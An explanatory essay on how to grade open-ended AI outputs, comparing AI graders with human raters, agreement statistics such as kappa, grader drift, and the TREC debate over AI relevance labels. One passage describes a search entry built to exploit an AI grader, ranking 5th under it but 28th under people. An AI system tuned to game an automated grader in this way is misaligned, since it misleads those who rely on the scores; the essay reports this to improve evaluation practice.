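# Evaluation standards that do not depend on AI graders, and how to keep them consistent over time

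## What a grading standard is and how it can go wrong

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input and grades the output. The grading standard is what counts as good enough in that test. It includes the written criteria, the graded examples, and the people or checks that apply them, because these determine what "good enough" means. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new model is better than the old one, and companies and governments use them to decide whether to rely on a system at all. Anyone who compares scores over several years also assumes that an 80 now means what an 80 meant at the start.

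### Why open-ended work needs a grader

For a multiple-choice question, the standard is an answer key, which a few lines of code can apply. Most published tests of language models still work roughly this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such tests from 2018 to 2024 and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which compares the output with a stored answer, and 40.7% relied on nothing else. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes a similar observation and adds that short questions with one right answer measure what a system knows, which is not enough to measure how much it would help a working scientist.

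An essay, a code review or a research plan has no answer key. Two good plans for the same study may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad plan can use all the right terms. Researchers used to handle this with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a text written by a person. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) points out that such counts often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity. A person or a model therefore has to read the output and judge it.

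*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, compares three kinds of grader: code, people and AI models. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails when a valid answer takes a form the programmer did not expect. The guide rates the quality of human grading as the gold standard, but people are slow and expensive. An AI grader, often called an "LLM judge" (after "large language model"), can handle large volumes of free text, but it may return different verdicts on the same text and needs calibration against people. Research reports are especially hard for all three to grade. Experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, the correct answer shifts as the underlying sources change, and a long text leaves more room for mistakes.

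### The parts of a grade

Suppose a team grades an AI assistant's research reports. Every quarter for three years, it draws 100 new reports, grades each one acceptable or unacceptable, and publishes the percentage that pass. That percentage depends on four things.

The items are the reports and the questions the assistant had to answer. If the questions get easier, the score goes up.

The criteria are what the team looks for. They are usually written as a rubric, which lists each criterion with its levels or points. For example, a rubric might give 0, 1 or 2 points for "every factual claim has a source that supports it".

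The grader is the person, program or AI model that applies the criteria to the items. A grader can score items one at a time or compare them in pairs, and the choice can change the result. Li and colleagues note that an AI grader may give one text a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it compares them directly.

The last part of a grading standard is the rule that turns verdicts into a score. Suppose the rubric has four criteria, and 90% of reports meet each one, independently of the others. Averaging the criteria gives a score of 90%, but passing only the reports that meet all four gives about 66% from the same verdicts.

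A grading standard is more than its rubric, because a line such as "claims are adequately supported" means little until somebody has decided a few dozen borderline cases. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between the concept, in this case a good report, and the instrument, which includes the guidelines, the scoring rules and the procedure for combining the results. A team can argue about whether it has defined a good report properly, and separately about whether its procedure picks out the reports that fit the definition. More people can usefully join the first argument than the second.

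### Reliability, validity, severity and drift

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent grading gives the same result. To check it, the team can grade the same 100 reports again next week, or give them to a second rater (a person who grades outputs), and see whether the same ones pass.

Validity is how well a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. If a grader passes reports for being long and confidently written, but readers need reports that are correct, its grades may be perfectly repeatable and still be invalid.

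Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested AI graders on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But it also favoured answers based on their position, departing by 19 percentage points from the even split that an unbiased grader would show. Because it repeated this mistake on every run, the mistake did not lower its reliability score. Reliability is also easier to study than validity, since it takes only a second run of the grader. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that research on AI graders has concentrated on reliability and left validity relatively unexplored.

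Severity is how strict a grader is, apart from the quality of what is graded. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured it for one AI grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked short science answers against checklists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every element. The grader gave credit for 10.4% of the elements that were absent and denied credit for 0.1% of those that were present, which made it lenient by about half a point out of ten.

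The project can often tolerate a grader whose severity is constant, but not one whose severity changes halfway through. If the quarterly grader is always slightly lenient, the published percentage will be too high every quarter, but a large improvement will still be visible.

Drift is a change over time in how a standard is applied to outputs of the same quality. Suppose that in every quarter 80 of the 100 reports are truly acceptable. In the first year the grader passes all 80, plus 2 of the 20 bad ones, and the team publishes 82%. By the third year the grader has become more lenient and passes 10 of the 20 bad ones, so the team publishes 90%. Readers would think the assistant had improved by eight points when it hadn't improved. The percentages alone can't show whether the assistant got better or the grader became more lenient.

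The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance called *Best Practice* in 2026. The guidance has a simple rule that comparisons across models or dates should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders. This is easy in a short project, but over three years raters leave and AI companies update or withdraw the models that do the grading, so following the rule for that long takes planning.

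### Measuring whether two graders agree

A team checks a grader against reference labels, which are the verdicts the team treats as correct. For open-ended work, a reference label is normally just what some people decided, and the way the team combines their decisions can change the result of the check a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI grading in medicine, describes an AI grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on 51%.

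The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the grader's verdict matches the reference label. Its well-known weakness is that a useless grader can score highly when most items have the same label. If 90 of the 100 reports are acceptable, a grader that approves all 100 without reading them has 90% agreement, even though it misses all 10 bad reports.

Kappa is agreement between two graders after subtracting what chance would produce:

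kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at its usual rate without regard to the content. Here, 90% of reports are labeled acceptable in the reference set, and the grader calls 100% acceptable. By chance, they would agree on "acceptable" in 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90 of cases and on "unacceptable" in 0.10 × 0 = 0 of cases, for a total of 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

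A second grader, which does read the reports, approves 85 of the 90 good ones and 5 of the 10 bad ones. Its agreement is also 90%, so percent agreement doesn't distinguish it from the first grader. But because it approves 90 reports in total, chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and its kappa is 0.44. One study in the health-care review had a similar gap, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

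Kappa has its own problem in a project that runs for years, because it changes with the share of reports that are good even when the grader stays the same. A grader that correctly grades 95% of good reports and 95% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the reports are good, 0.76 if 90% are good, and 0.41 if 98% are good. So as the assistant improves, kappa falls, and a team that watches only kappa may conclude that its grader is getting worse.

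Other borrowed statistics have the same problem to a greater degree. Zhu computed KR-20, which measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the AI grader's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the grader's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. KR-20 therefore mostly reflects the answers rather than the grader's reliability.

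Zhu advises reporting two error rates separately: how often the grader accepts what it should reject, and how often it rejects what it should accept. For the grader that approved everything, those rates are 100% and 0%, so the problem would be hard to overlook.

When grades are points on a scale, evaluators often report rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two graders place the items. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). A grader that marks every report ten points too low still puts them in the right order, so its rank correlation is 1. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average distance between the AI grader's marks and the human ones, and a separate kappa for the pass/fail decision.

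### How AI grading spread

Norman and colleagues trace the use of AI graders to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two 2023 projects for comparing chatbots. The practice then spread quickly, though estimates of how quickly differ. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. AI graders appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, leaving it less common than AI grading. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated an AI grader against human evaluation.

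Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, ran a keyword search on a larger collection and found a less dramatic change. They found no papers using modern AI graders before 2023, then 19, 109 and 224 in the three years that followed. The last figure is roughly 13% of that year's papers. The share of papers using human evaluation showed no downward trend, staying between 34% and 42% every year since 2018.

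Much of the gap probably comes from method. Schmidtová and colleagues describe their counts as a conservative lower bound, whereas Yang and colleagues kept only tasks with open-ended output, where an AI grader is most useful. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that half of the long-form generation papers checked by hand used AI graders, which supports the higher figure for that kind of work. The keyword count also raises doubts about validation, since 38.6% of the papers with an AI grader reported no human evaluation.

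AI graders are attractive because expert grading is expensive and slow. RAND, the American research institute, names this as the main constraint on evaluating language models at scale. Finding out whether an AI grader's verdicts are good enough to replace an expert's requires studies that compare the two.

### Four places to put the standard

Evaluators disagree about who or what should set the grading standard. Some would let AI graders set it, provided that someone has validated their verdicts against people's. Others hold that people must decide what counts as good, and that AI graders can only assist them. A third group would rely as much as possible on checks that need no one's opinion, such as running a program or confirming that a quotation appears in the cited source. A fourth would have AI graders do most of the grading while people grade a small sample, and would use that sample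 to estimate and correct the AI graders' errors. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that the International Network suggests evaluators consider.

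## The case for AI graders checked against people

Supporters of this view want people to grade a sample of the work, and an AI grader to take over once its verdicts match those people's closely enough. The AI grader only has to stand in for a typical rater about as well as a second person would, and be much cheaper. Supporters don't have to believe that it has good judgement of its own.

AI graders are cheaper and faster than people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Production* (2026), a blog post for software teams, puts the cost of one verdict from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at about half a cent. Grading 1,000 outputs would cost about $5 and take four minutes, compared with $1,000 and three days for people paid $1 per label. These are rough estimates, and the cost gap is wider for specialist work because experts charge more than $1 per label.

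*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) adds that AI graders avoid some human problems, such as fatigue and misread guidelines. An AI grader also gets the same rubric wording for every report, while human raters may interpret the same rubric differently.

### How closely AI graders agree with people

The best-known evidence is from MT-Bench, a 2023 project for comparing chatbots, in which people and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Production* reports that GPT-4 agreed with the human raters up to 85% of the time, which is similar to how often people agree with each other. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and choosing between chat replies is very different from judging professional work.

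GDPval, an OpenAI test from 2025, is a much harder case. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited experts from each occupation to grade work on the 220 public tasks. Each expert received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time expert work, or somewhat less if experts ranked several models' work together.

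The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues then trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Supporters of AI grading can fairly call that close, though a coin toss would agree with an expert half the time if there were no ties, so the grader covers 16 of the 21 percentage points between chance and a second expert. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison, calls the automated grader experimental, and doesn't provide automated results for every public task.

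*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, uses scores on a scale instead of choices between pairs. It compares five ways of setting up an AI grader on four sets of expert-graded work: argumentative essays, long answers about biology, biology tasks for AI agents, and attempts to make models produce harmful output. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into a single prompt, did best. It reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline AI graders. More elaborate methods, such as having a model refine the rubric, tended to do worse.

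RAND also had nonexperts grade essays and biology answers. In several cases the AI grader came as close to the experts' scores as the nonexperts did, or closer, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues describe this part as a small, preliminary pilot, so the result could change with more raters. It still matters to projects that can't afford experts and must choose between an AI grader and nonexperts. It doesn't show that AI can replace experts, because the experts' scores were the standard for comparison. Some researchers who study search engines do claim that AI can replace the people who assess relevance.

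### The alternative annotator test

A team comparing agreement figures, such as 66% and 71%, still has to decide whether they are close enough to stop paying experts. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues designed, gives a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items that they have all graded.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and an AI grader have each marked the same 100 research reports acceptable or unacceptable. The test works as follows.

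1. Leave Ana out. For each report, find the share of the remaining raters (Ben and Carla) who gave the same verdict as the AI grader, and the share who gave the same verdict as Ana.
2. Count how often each one matched Ben and Carla at least as well as the other did. Say the AI grader matched them better on 14 reports, Ana matched them better on 16, and the other 70 were draws. Draws count for both, so the AI grader scores 84% and Ana 86%.
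3. Subtract an allowance, written ε, from Ana's score, because human grading costs more. If ε is 0.15, Ana's score falls to 71%.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI grader's score exceeds Ana's reduced score by more than luck would explain. Here the p-value is about 0.01, so the AI grader beats Ana.
5. Do the same with Ben left out, and then with Carla left out. Apply a correction for running several related tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the wins are false ones.
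6. If the AI grader beats at least half of the raters, it passes. A team can set a stricter threshold when mistakes are costly.

In symbols, the AI grader beats rater j if the data reject the hypothesis

ρ(AI) ≤ ρ(j) − ε

where each ρ is the score from step 2.

In the example, the AI grader "beat" Ana only because of the allowance, since Ana was slightly closer to her colleagues than it was. If ε were 0.10, the p-value would be about 0.07 and the AI grader would lose. The team still has to judge how much quality to give up for a lower price. The test expresses that judgement as one number, ε, which the team should choose before it sees the results.

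Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models and four prompting techniques. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one technique. That is encouraging, but a single pass is a low bar when there are so many combinations to try on each dataset. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, with models passing in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task.

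*AltRA-Test* also changes the procedure so that not every rater has to grade every item, which suits long projects, where the same raters rarely stay to the end. For each item, it forms a panel from a few of the available human grades, drawn at random, then makes a mixed panel by replacing one of those grades with the AI grader's. It repeats this many times. The AI grader passes if the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as the all-human panels do. About 100 items are often enough.

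Both tests treat the other raters' verdicts as correct. If Ana, Ben and Carla all give too much credit to confident writing, an AI grader with the same weakness will pass easily. A pass also applies only to the model, the prompt and the kind of work that the team tested.

### Google's guidance on auditing AI graders

Google published guidance on auditing AI graders in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Google's conclusion that these graders "are not objective arbiters of truth". The guidance recommends three ways to audit them.

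A team should check that the grader is stable by running it several times on the same output and measuring how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. The team should also compare the grader's scores with those of human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement, such as kappa. Google recommends using more than one grader. Separate graders can each score a single criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. At least two different models can also grade the same output, and growing disagreement between them may be an early sign, before any human review, that the grading is getting worse. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes.

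Google's advice to give each criterion its own grader conflicts with RAND's results, in which splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than using one rubric. Other evidence supports Google. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked AI graders whether a response broke a rule, first showing the rule alone and then as part of a longer set. When a chatbot encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the rule against regulated advice alone, but none when it checked the whole set. In nearly all such inconsistencies, the grader was more lenient with the longer set, and the inconsistencies became more common as the set grew.

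The tasks may explain the difference. RAND's graders scored quality, while Liao and colleagues looked for violations in rule sets that can be very long. A project with a short rubric can probably start with a single prompt, but it should check that a criterion gets the same verdict when the grader sees it alone, because using one rubric for everything doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts.

Google's documentation for web developers suggests that such a check can start with a small set of human labels. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* gives the example of 10 outputs that should pass and 20 that should fail, with both obvious and subtle failures. Including more failures than passes is sensible because failures test whether the grader catches bad work. With only 20 failures, though, a grader that catches 18 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 70%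 to 97%. A set this size is enough to expose a useless grader, but not to show a small change from one year to the next.

### The objection from measurement

Critics of this approach accept the agreement figures but doubt that they show a grader can tell good work from bad. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models grade feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Percent agreement can hide this weakness. If 90% of the feedback is correct, a grader with those rates still agrees with the reference labels about 89% of the time.

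Norman and colleagues looked for this kind of overstatement on a larger scale. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 AI graders from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the graders agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well AI graders discriminate.

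Chance agreement explains only part of the gap. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (A is better, B is better, or a tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie. Suppose people call a fifth of pairs ties, and the AI grader never does, choosing A and B equally often. If it agrees with people on 85% of the other pairs, it agrees on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement is then 40%, and kappa is 0.47, which is close to what the study found. On this reading, the graders are decent at picking a winner but poor at recognising when people see no difference. A project that only needs to know which of two systems is better may find that acceptable.

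The same study has a result that is harder to explain away. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is correct instead of which answer people liked. Newer models also improved much more on one benchmark than on the other:

| OpenAI model | Kappa on MT-Bench (preference) | Kappa on JudgeBench (correctness) |
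|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

So these graders got much better at recognising correct answers but barely better at matching people's preferences. One possible reason is that people's votes are too inconsistent for any grader to match them much better. If so, evaluators can no longer use agreement with those votes to distinguish a good grader from an excellent one.

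*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) examines how much understanding a grader needs to agree with people. It is a study of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The researchers built simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length. Across five public sets of labels, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. The makers of RewardBench, one of the five sets, had tried to remove length as a clue by ensuring that preferred answers were not longer than rejected ones. This reversed the clue, so that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

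If the two studies' figures are comparable, the AI graders' 79% to 85% agreement on MT-Bench is only 11 to 18 points above the 67% reached by a predictor that understands nothing, compared with 29 to 35 points above a coin toss. The graders may still be judging content, since people may prefer longer answers because they contain more, and a grader that read every word would often choose them too. A high agreement score on such a test can't show whether the graders are judging content or relying on surface features.

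Chen and colleagues therefore also tested more directly whether seven AI graders could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim overreach, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, and human raters confirmed which edits did this. The graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. They were better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more confident.

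This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use AI graders on research reports, which often overclaim. It covers only one quality and comes from deliberately small edits, so graders may do better with more obvious mistakes.

### Better validation

Supporters of AI grading can accept nearly all of this evidence, because it shows that teams have checked their graders badly, a problem they can fix. Norman and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose that a team report kappa as its main figure, show each pair in both orders, run the grader at least three times, and test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. If a grader gives almost the same verdicts on every run, the team should explicitly check it for position bias before calling it reliable. The work of Chen and colleagues also suggests inserting known faults into good reports to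 see whether the verdicts change.

Teams can also reduce some biases once they have found them. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine methods for doing so with five AI graders. One method improved Claude Sonnet 4's result by 11.5 percentage points. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the best overall result, with 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549 at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. The largest bias was towards certain styles, mostly formatted text over plain prose. Several graders clearly preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Norman and colleagues had found almost no length bias in any of their 21 graders. The two studies measured length bias differently, so a team shouldn't assume that a published bias figure holds for its own grader and rubric.

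Some evidence from everyday use suggests that this kind of work improves AI graders. MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month, uses 21 AI graders to look for unsafe or poor responses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the graders' flags pointed to a real problem, so analysts were spending their time on false alarms. The company softened the rubrics, chose a model for each grader separately, and raised a flag only when repeated runs all agreed that a response had failed. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and 49% of flags were then correct. The graders still caught every case in a test set of very bad responses that the team had made up. However, that set contained only egregious failures, and softer rubrics and unanimous votes are most likely to miss subtle ones.

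Tools for this work are also improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* presents a statistical model that assesses an AI grader in the same analysis as the evaluation's main question. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for testing graders. A team can also use its human grades to correct the AI grader's average, rather than only to approve or reject the grader.

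Better validation does raise the cost of AI grading above half a cent per verdict. If the assistant starts making new kinds of mistakes, a grader checked on last year's reports may not be reliable on this year's, so a three-year project has to keep paying for new reference labels from people who can spot those mistakes. RAND advises validating AI graders against subject experts before using them, and the cost of those experts made AI graders attractive in the first place.

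## The case for standards held by people

Defenders of human-held standards think a team should keep treating experts' verdicts as correct even after validating an AI grader against them, because the grader can at most predict what people would decide. They make three separate arguments, some stronger than others, based on what a grade means, what an AI-written answer key can measure, and the need for someone to be accountable for a verdict.

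Much of the debate comes from research on search engines, where evaluators have maintained human standards for over thirty years.

### Usefulness to people

A search result is good if it helps the person who is searching. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) gives as its main concern about letting AI grade search results that LLMs "are not people." In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue further that an AI grader that scores a document and a search engine that ranks it are doing the same job, since both predict whether a person would find the document useful. The person's own verdict has a different status because it is what both are trying to predict.

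*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid AI grader as one whose measurements fit human intuition and capture usefulness to real people.

The argument is hard to fault when it is applied to the people who use the output, but the people who grade it are often somebody else. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft chose the grading prompt for its search engine, Bing, by checking AI labels against feedback from real searchers, and found that AI could predict what searchers wanted substantially better than third-party human judges could.

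Searchers still set the standard at Bing, and Microsoft regularly compares the AI labels with those of trained raters. The example therefore narrows the argument rather than refuting it. The authority to set the standard belongs to the user. A contractor, like a model, can only predict what the user would want, and the model may predict it better.

The argument also covers only qualities that depend on somebody's needs, such as whether a research report is useful to a policy analyst. It doesn't extend to checking that a quotation appears in the cited source.

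### How TREC holds a standard for years

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) every year since the early 1990s. Research groups use it to test their search systems on shared tasks, called tracks. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how NIST, where Soboroff works, produces the reference labels.

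A rater invents a topic, which is a detailed description of a search need. The research groups run their systems on a fixed collection of documents, and each system returns a ranked list for the topic. The collection is too big for anyone to read, so NIST merges the top documents from every list into a pool. The rater who invented the topic then reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant, in effect choosing which ones would go into a hypothetical report. This brings the rater about as close to being the user as a test allows, though Soboroff admits that the task is artificial.

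The documents, topics and labels together make a test collection, which researchers can use for years to score new systems without more grading. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

The relevance labels on such a collection can't drift, because nobody applies the standard afresh. But if a new kind of system finds good documents that none of the old systems found, it gets no credit for them. Soboroff says pooled labels are still useful for later systems as long as the collection has certain properties. Dietz and colleagues are less confident, because newer search methods often return documents that nobody has judged, and many established collections are becoming less useful for testing them.

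### The ceiling argument

Soboroff's main objection to AI-written labels applies even if the AI is very good. A system gets the top score by matching the answer key completely, so it loses points wherever it is right and the key is wrong.

Suppose that five documents, A to E, answer a question. An AI model writes an answer key that lists A, B, C and D, omits E, and wrongly includes F. A search engine built on the same model returns A, B, C, D and F and scores five out of five. A better search engine returns A to E but scores only four, so the improvement looks like a decline.

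Soboroff states the point as a theorem. Let R be the set of documents that the key marks as relevant to a search, and let E(A, R) be the score of a ranking A against that key. Assume that E is highest when every document in R comes before every document outside it. If A is such a ranking, then for any other ranking A′

E(A′, R) ≤ E(A, R)

To beat A, the ranking A′ would have to put more relevant documents at the top. But R already contains every document that counts as relevant, so the metric scores anything else A′ finds as a mistake.

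In a project that lasts several years, a third-year system can't earn a higher score by being better than the model that wrote the labels in the first year. Soboroff expects the newer system to score worse than the old model, because to be better it must return documents that the answer key leaves out or marks as irrelevant.

But the theorem applies no matter who wrote the answer key, so human labels impose a ceiling too, as Soboroff concedes. A second rater's labels would get less than full marks if scored like a system's output against the first rater's. The ceiling argument therefore favors human labels only when combined with the argument about usefulness. If the searcher's verdict settles what is relevant, no system can judge relevance better than the searcher. But whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on anyone's verdict, so human labels impose a real ceiling there, as AI labels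 do, and the human ceiling could be lower.

Soboroff also allows an exception for a grader that has more information than the systems it grades, such as a model trained on human labels for the same topics. An expert's rubric or reference answer could give an AI grader of research reports a similar advantage.

It is harder to say whether a model can recognise work that is better than it could produce. Soboroff doubts this for search, because anyone with a model that judged relevance well would use it as the search engine. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* offers a possible reply, that the judging model may cost too much to run as a search engine. Soboroff's argument seems weaker for reports and essays anyway, because an AI grader that reads each new report has no fixed list of right answers and may accept a good finding that it would not have produced itself. Such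 a grader is limited by the best work it can recognise, which nobody can infer from the best work it can write.

### The dispute over replacing TREC's raters

In 2024, Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues compared human labels with those of an AI grader called UMBRELA on a TREC track. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring the performance of whole systems, and that keeping people involved had no obvious benefit. Soboroff, who made the ceiling argument that same year, was a co-author.

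The main evidence was a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89 between the human and AI rankings of 75 systems. This means the two rankings differ on the order of about 5% of pairs of systems.

Clarke and Dietz replied that this was nothing new. A 2023 study had found a correlation of 0.86 and had warned against abandoning human raters. Clarke and Dietz also point out that a contest with some very weak entries makes any grader look good, because everyone can tell the weak entries from the strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, the correlation fell to 0.51, which means that people and the AI grader disagreed on 24% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the grader chose at random. The top of the table matters most to researchers because they usually want to know whether they have beaten the best existing system.

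This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't decisive. Any grader, human or AI, has trouble ranking systems that are close in quality. Raters had judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz accept that noise could explain some of the differences. The most informative comparison would be with a second team of human raters ranking the same 20 systems, but their reply doesn't include one.

Their other evidence is harder to attribute to noise. Clarke's own team had entered a system designed to exploit AI grading. It gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and ordered them mainly by those grades. The entry ranked 5th under the AI grader and 28th under human graders.

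The team's other entry used AI grades to reorder the results of a standard system, and under human labels it rose from 9th place to 4th. So the AI grades did contain real information about what people find relevant. Developers will therefore want to build AI grading into their systems, but the AI grader will then no longer be an independent check. When Clarke and Dietz simulated every team doing this, the human and AI orderings moved further apart.

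Upadhyay and colleagues therefore seem to be right about a fairly narrow case, in which the systems vary widely in quality and nobody has built them to score well with the grader. Those conditions probably won't last for a benchmark that developers work towards for three years.

The two sides have since moved closer. Nick Craswell of Microsoft, another of Upadhyay's co-authors, wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with Clarke and Dietz. The paper accepts AI graders with safeguards and continual checks against human judgment. In 2026 TREC also had a track for the graders themselves, called TREC Auto-Judge. Participants had until October to submit predicted scores for each system, and the organisers aim to learn how different AI graders compare with manual labelling, which serves as the reference.

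### Answering for a verdict

Even if an AI grader agreed perfectly with experts and imposed no ceiling, a student who failed an exam could still ask who decided the result, on what grounds, and how to challenge it.

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), an Ofqual working paper, explains the reasoning behind the policy. It starts from the five principles that the UK government asks its regulators to apply to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", which is the chance to challenge a decision and have it put right.

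An AI grader can write an explanation for every mark, but Williamson warns that the explanation may not describe how the model reached the mark. A student might rebut every point in the explanation without addressing the actual reason for the mark.

Some philosophers and legal scholars think it is a double standard to demand explanations from AI graders, because human markers can't fully explain their decisions either. Williamson contrasts their view with Maclure's argument that it is a mistake to compare a model with a lone human mind. Exam boards train markers, align their marking with a principal examiner's, monitor their marks and investigate complaints, so that the institution can catch individual markers' mistakes.

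The reply is only partly convincing, since an exam board could build training, monitoring and appeals around an AI grader too. But somebody would have to hear those appeals, and would need the expertise to see that a mark was wrong and the authority to change it. Accountability seems to require such people, though it doesn't obviously require a person to mark every script. Williamson treats how much human involvement is enough as an open question.

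A token reviewer is not enough. On one legal view that Williamson cites, if a person automatically approves whatever the AI decides, the AI is the decision-maker. Even a conscientious reviewer may be worse at checking grades than at grading, especially when most grades are right and the reviewer can skip the thinking that grading requires. A team that grades research reports could sensibly guard against this by having raters record their own verdicts before they see the AI grader's.

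Williamson also worries that AI marking would erode human expertise. Many examiners are working teachers who take what they learn from marking back to the classroom. If AI did the marking, fewer people would have that experience, so fewer could tell when the AI had gone wrong. A three-year project has the same problem on a smaller scale if its raters stop grading in the first year and have to settle a dispute in the third.

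AI can still have a role in the process. Williamson sees promise in using it to check human marking. Soboroff suggests a similar use for TREC, but warns that people are too ready to defer when a computer asks whether they meant to choose the other answer.

How much accountability matters depends on what people do with the score. A quarterly pass rate for an AI assistant doesn't decide who gets a university place, as an exam result can. But if a hospital or a government decides to rely on the assistant because of that rate, someone should be able to defend the verdicts behind it.

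### Experts who know the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could answer research questions that have no answer key, and relied entirely on people to judge the results. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, separate credit for experiments, and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for such a conference.

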